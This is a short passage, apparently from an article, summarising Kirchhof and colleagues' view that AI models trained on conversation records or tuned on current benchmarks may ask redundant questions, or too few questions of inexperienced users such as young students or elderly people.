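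Some researchers may prefer to train models on records of good conversations and let the models learn when to ask questions. Kirchhof and colleagues agree that this can largely work for standard exchanges, such as a customer-service agent filling in a form. The risk is that a model learns which questions usually come next and asks for information the user has already given.

Users also differ in how much help they need to specify a task. A programmer may specify it fully in the first message, while a young student or an elderly person may need to answer several questions before the assistant can help. Kirchhof and colleagues note that current tests under-represent these less experienced users and consist mostly of clear questions with one answer. A model tuned on such tests will probably ask these users too few questions.
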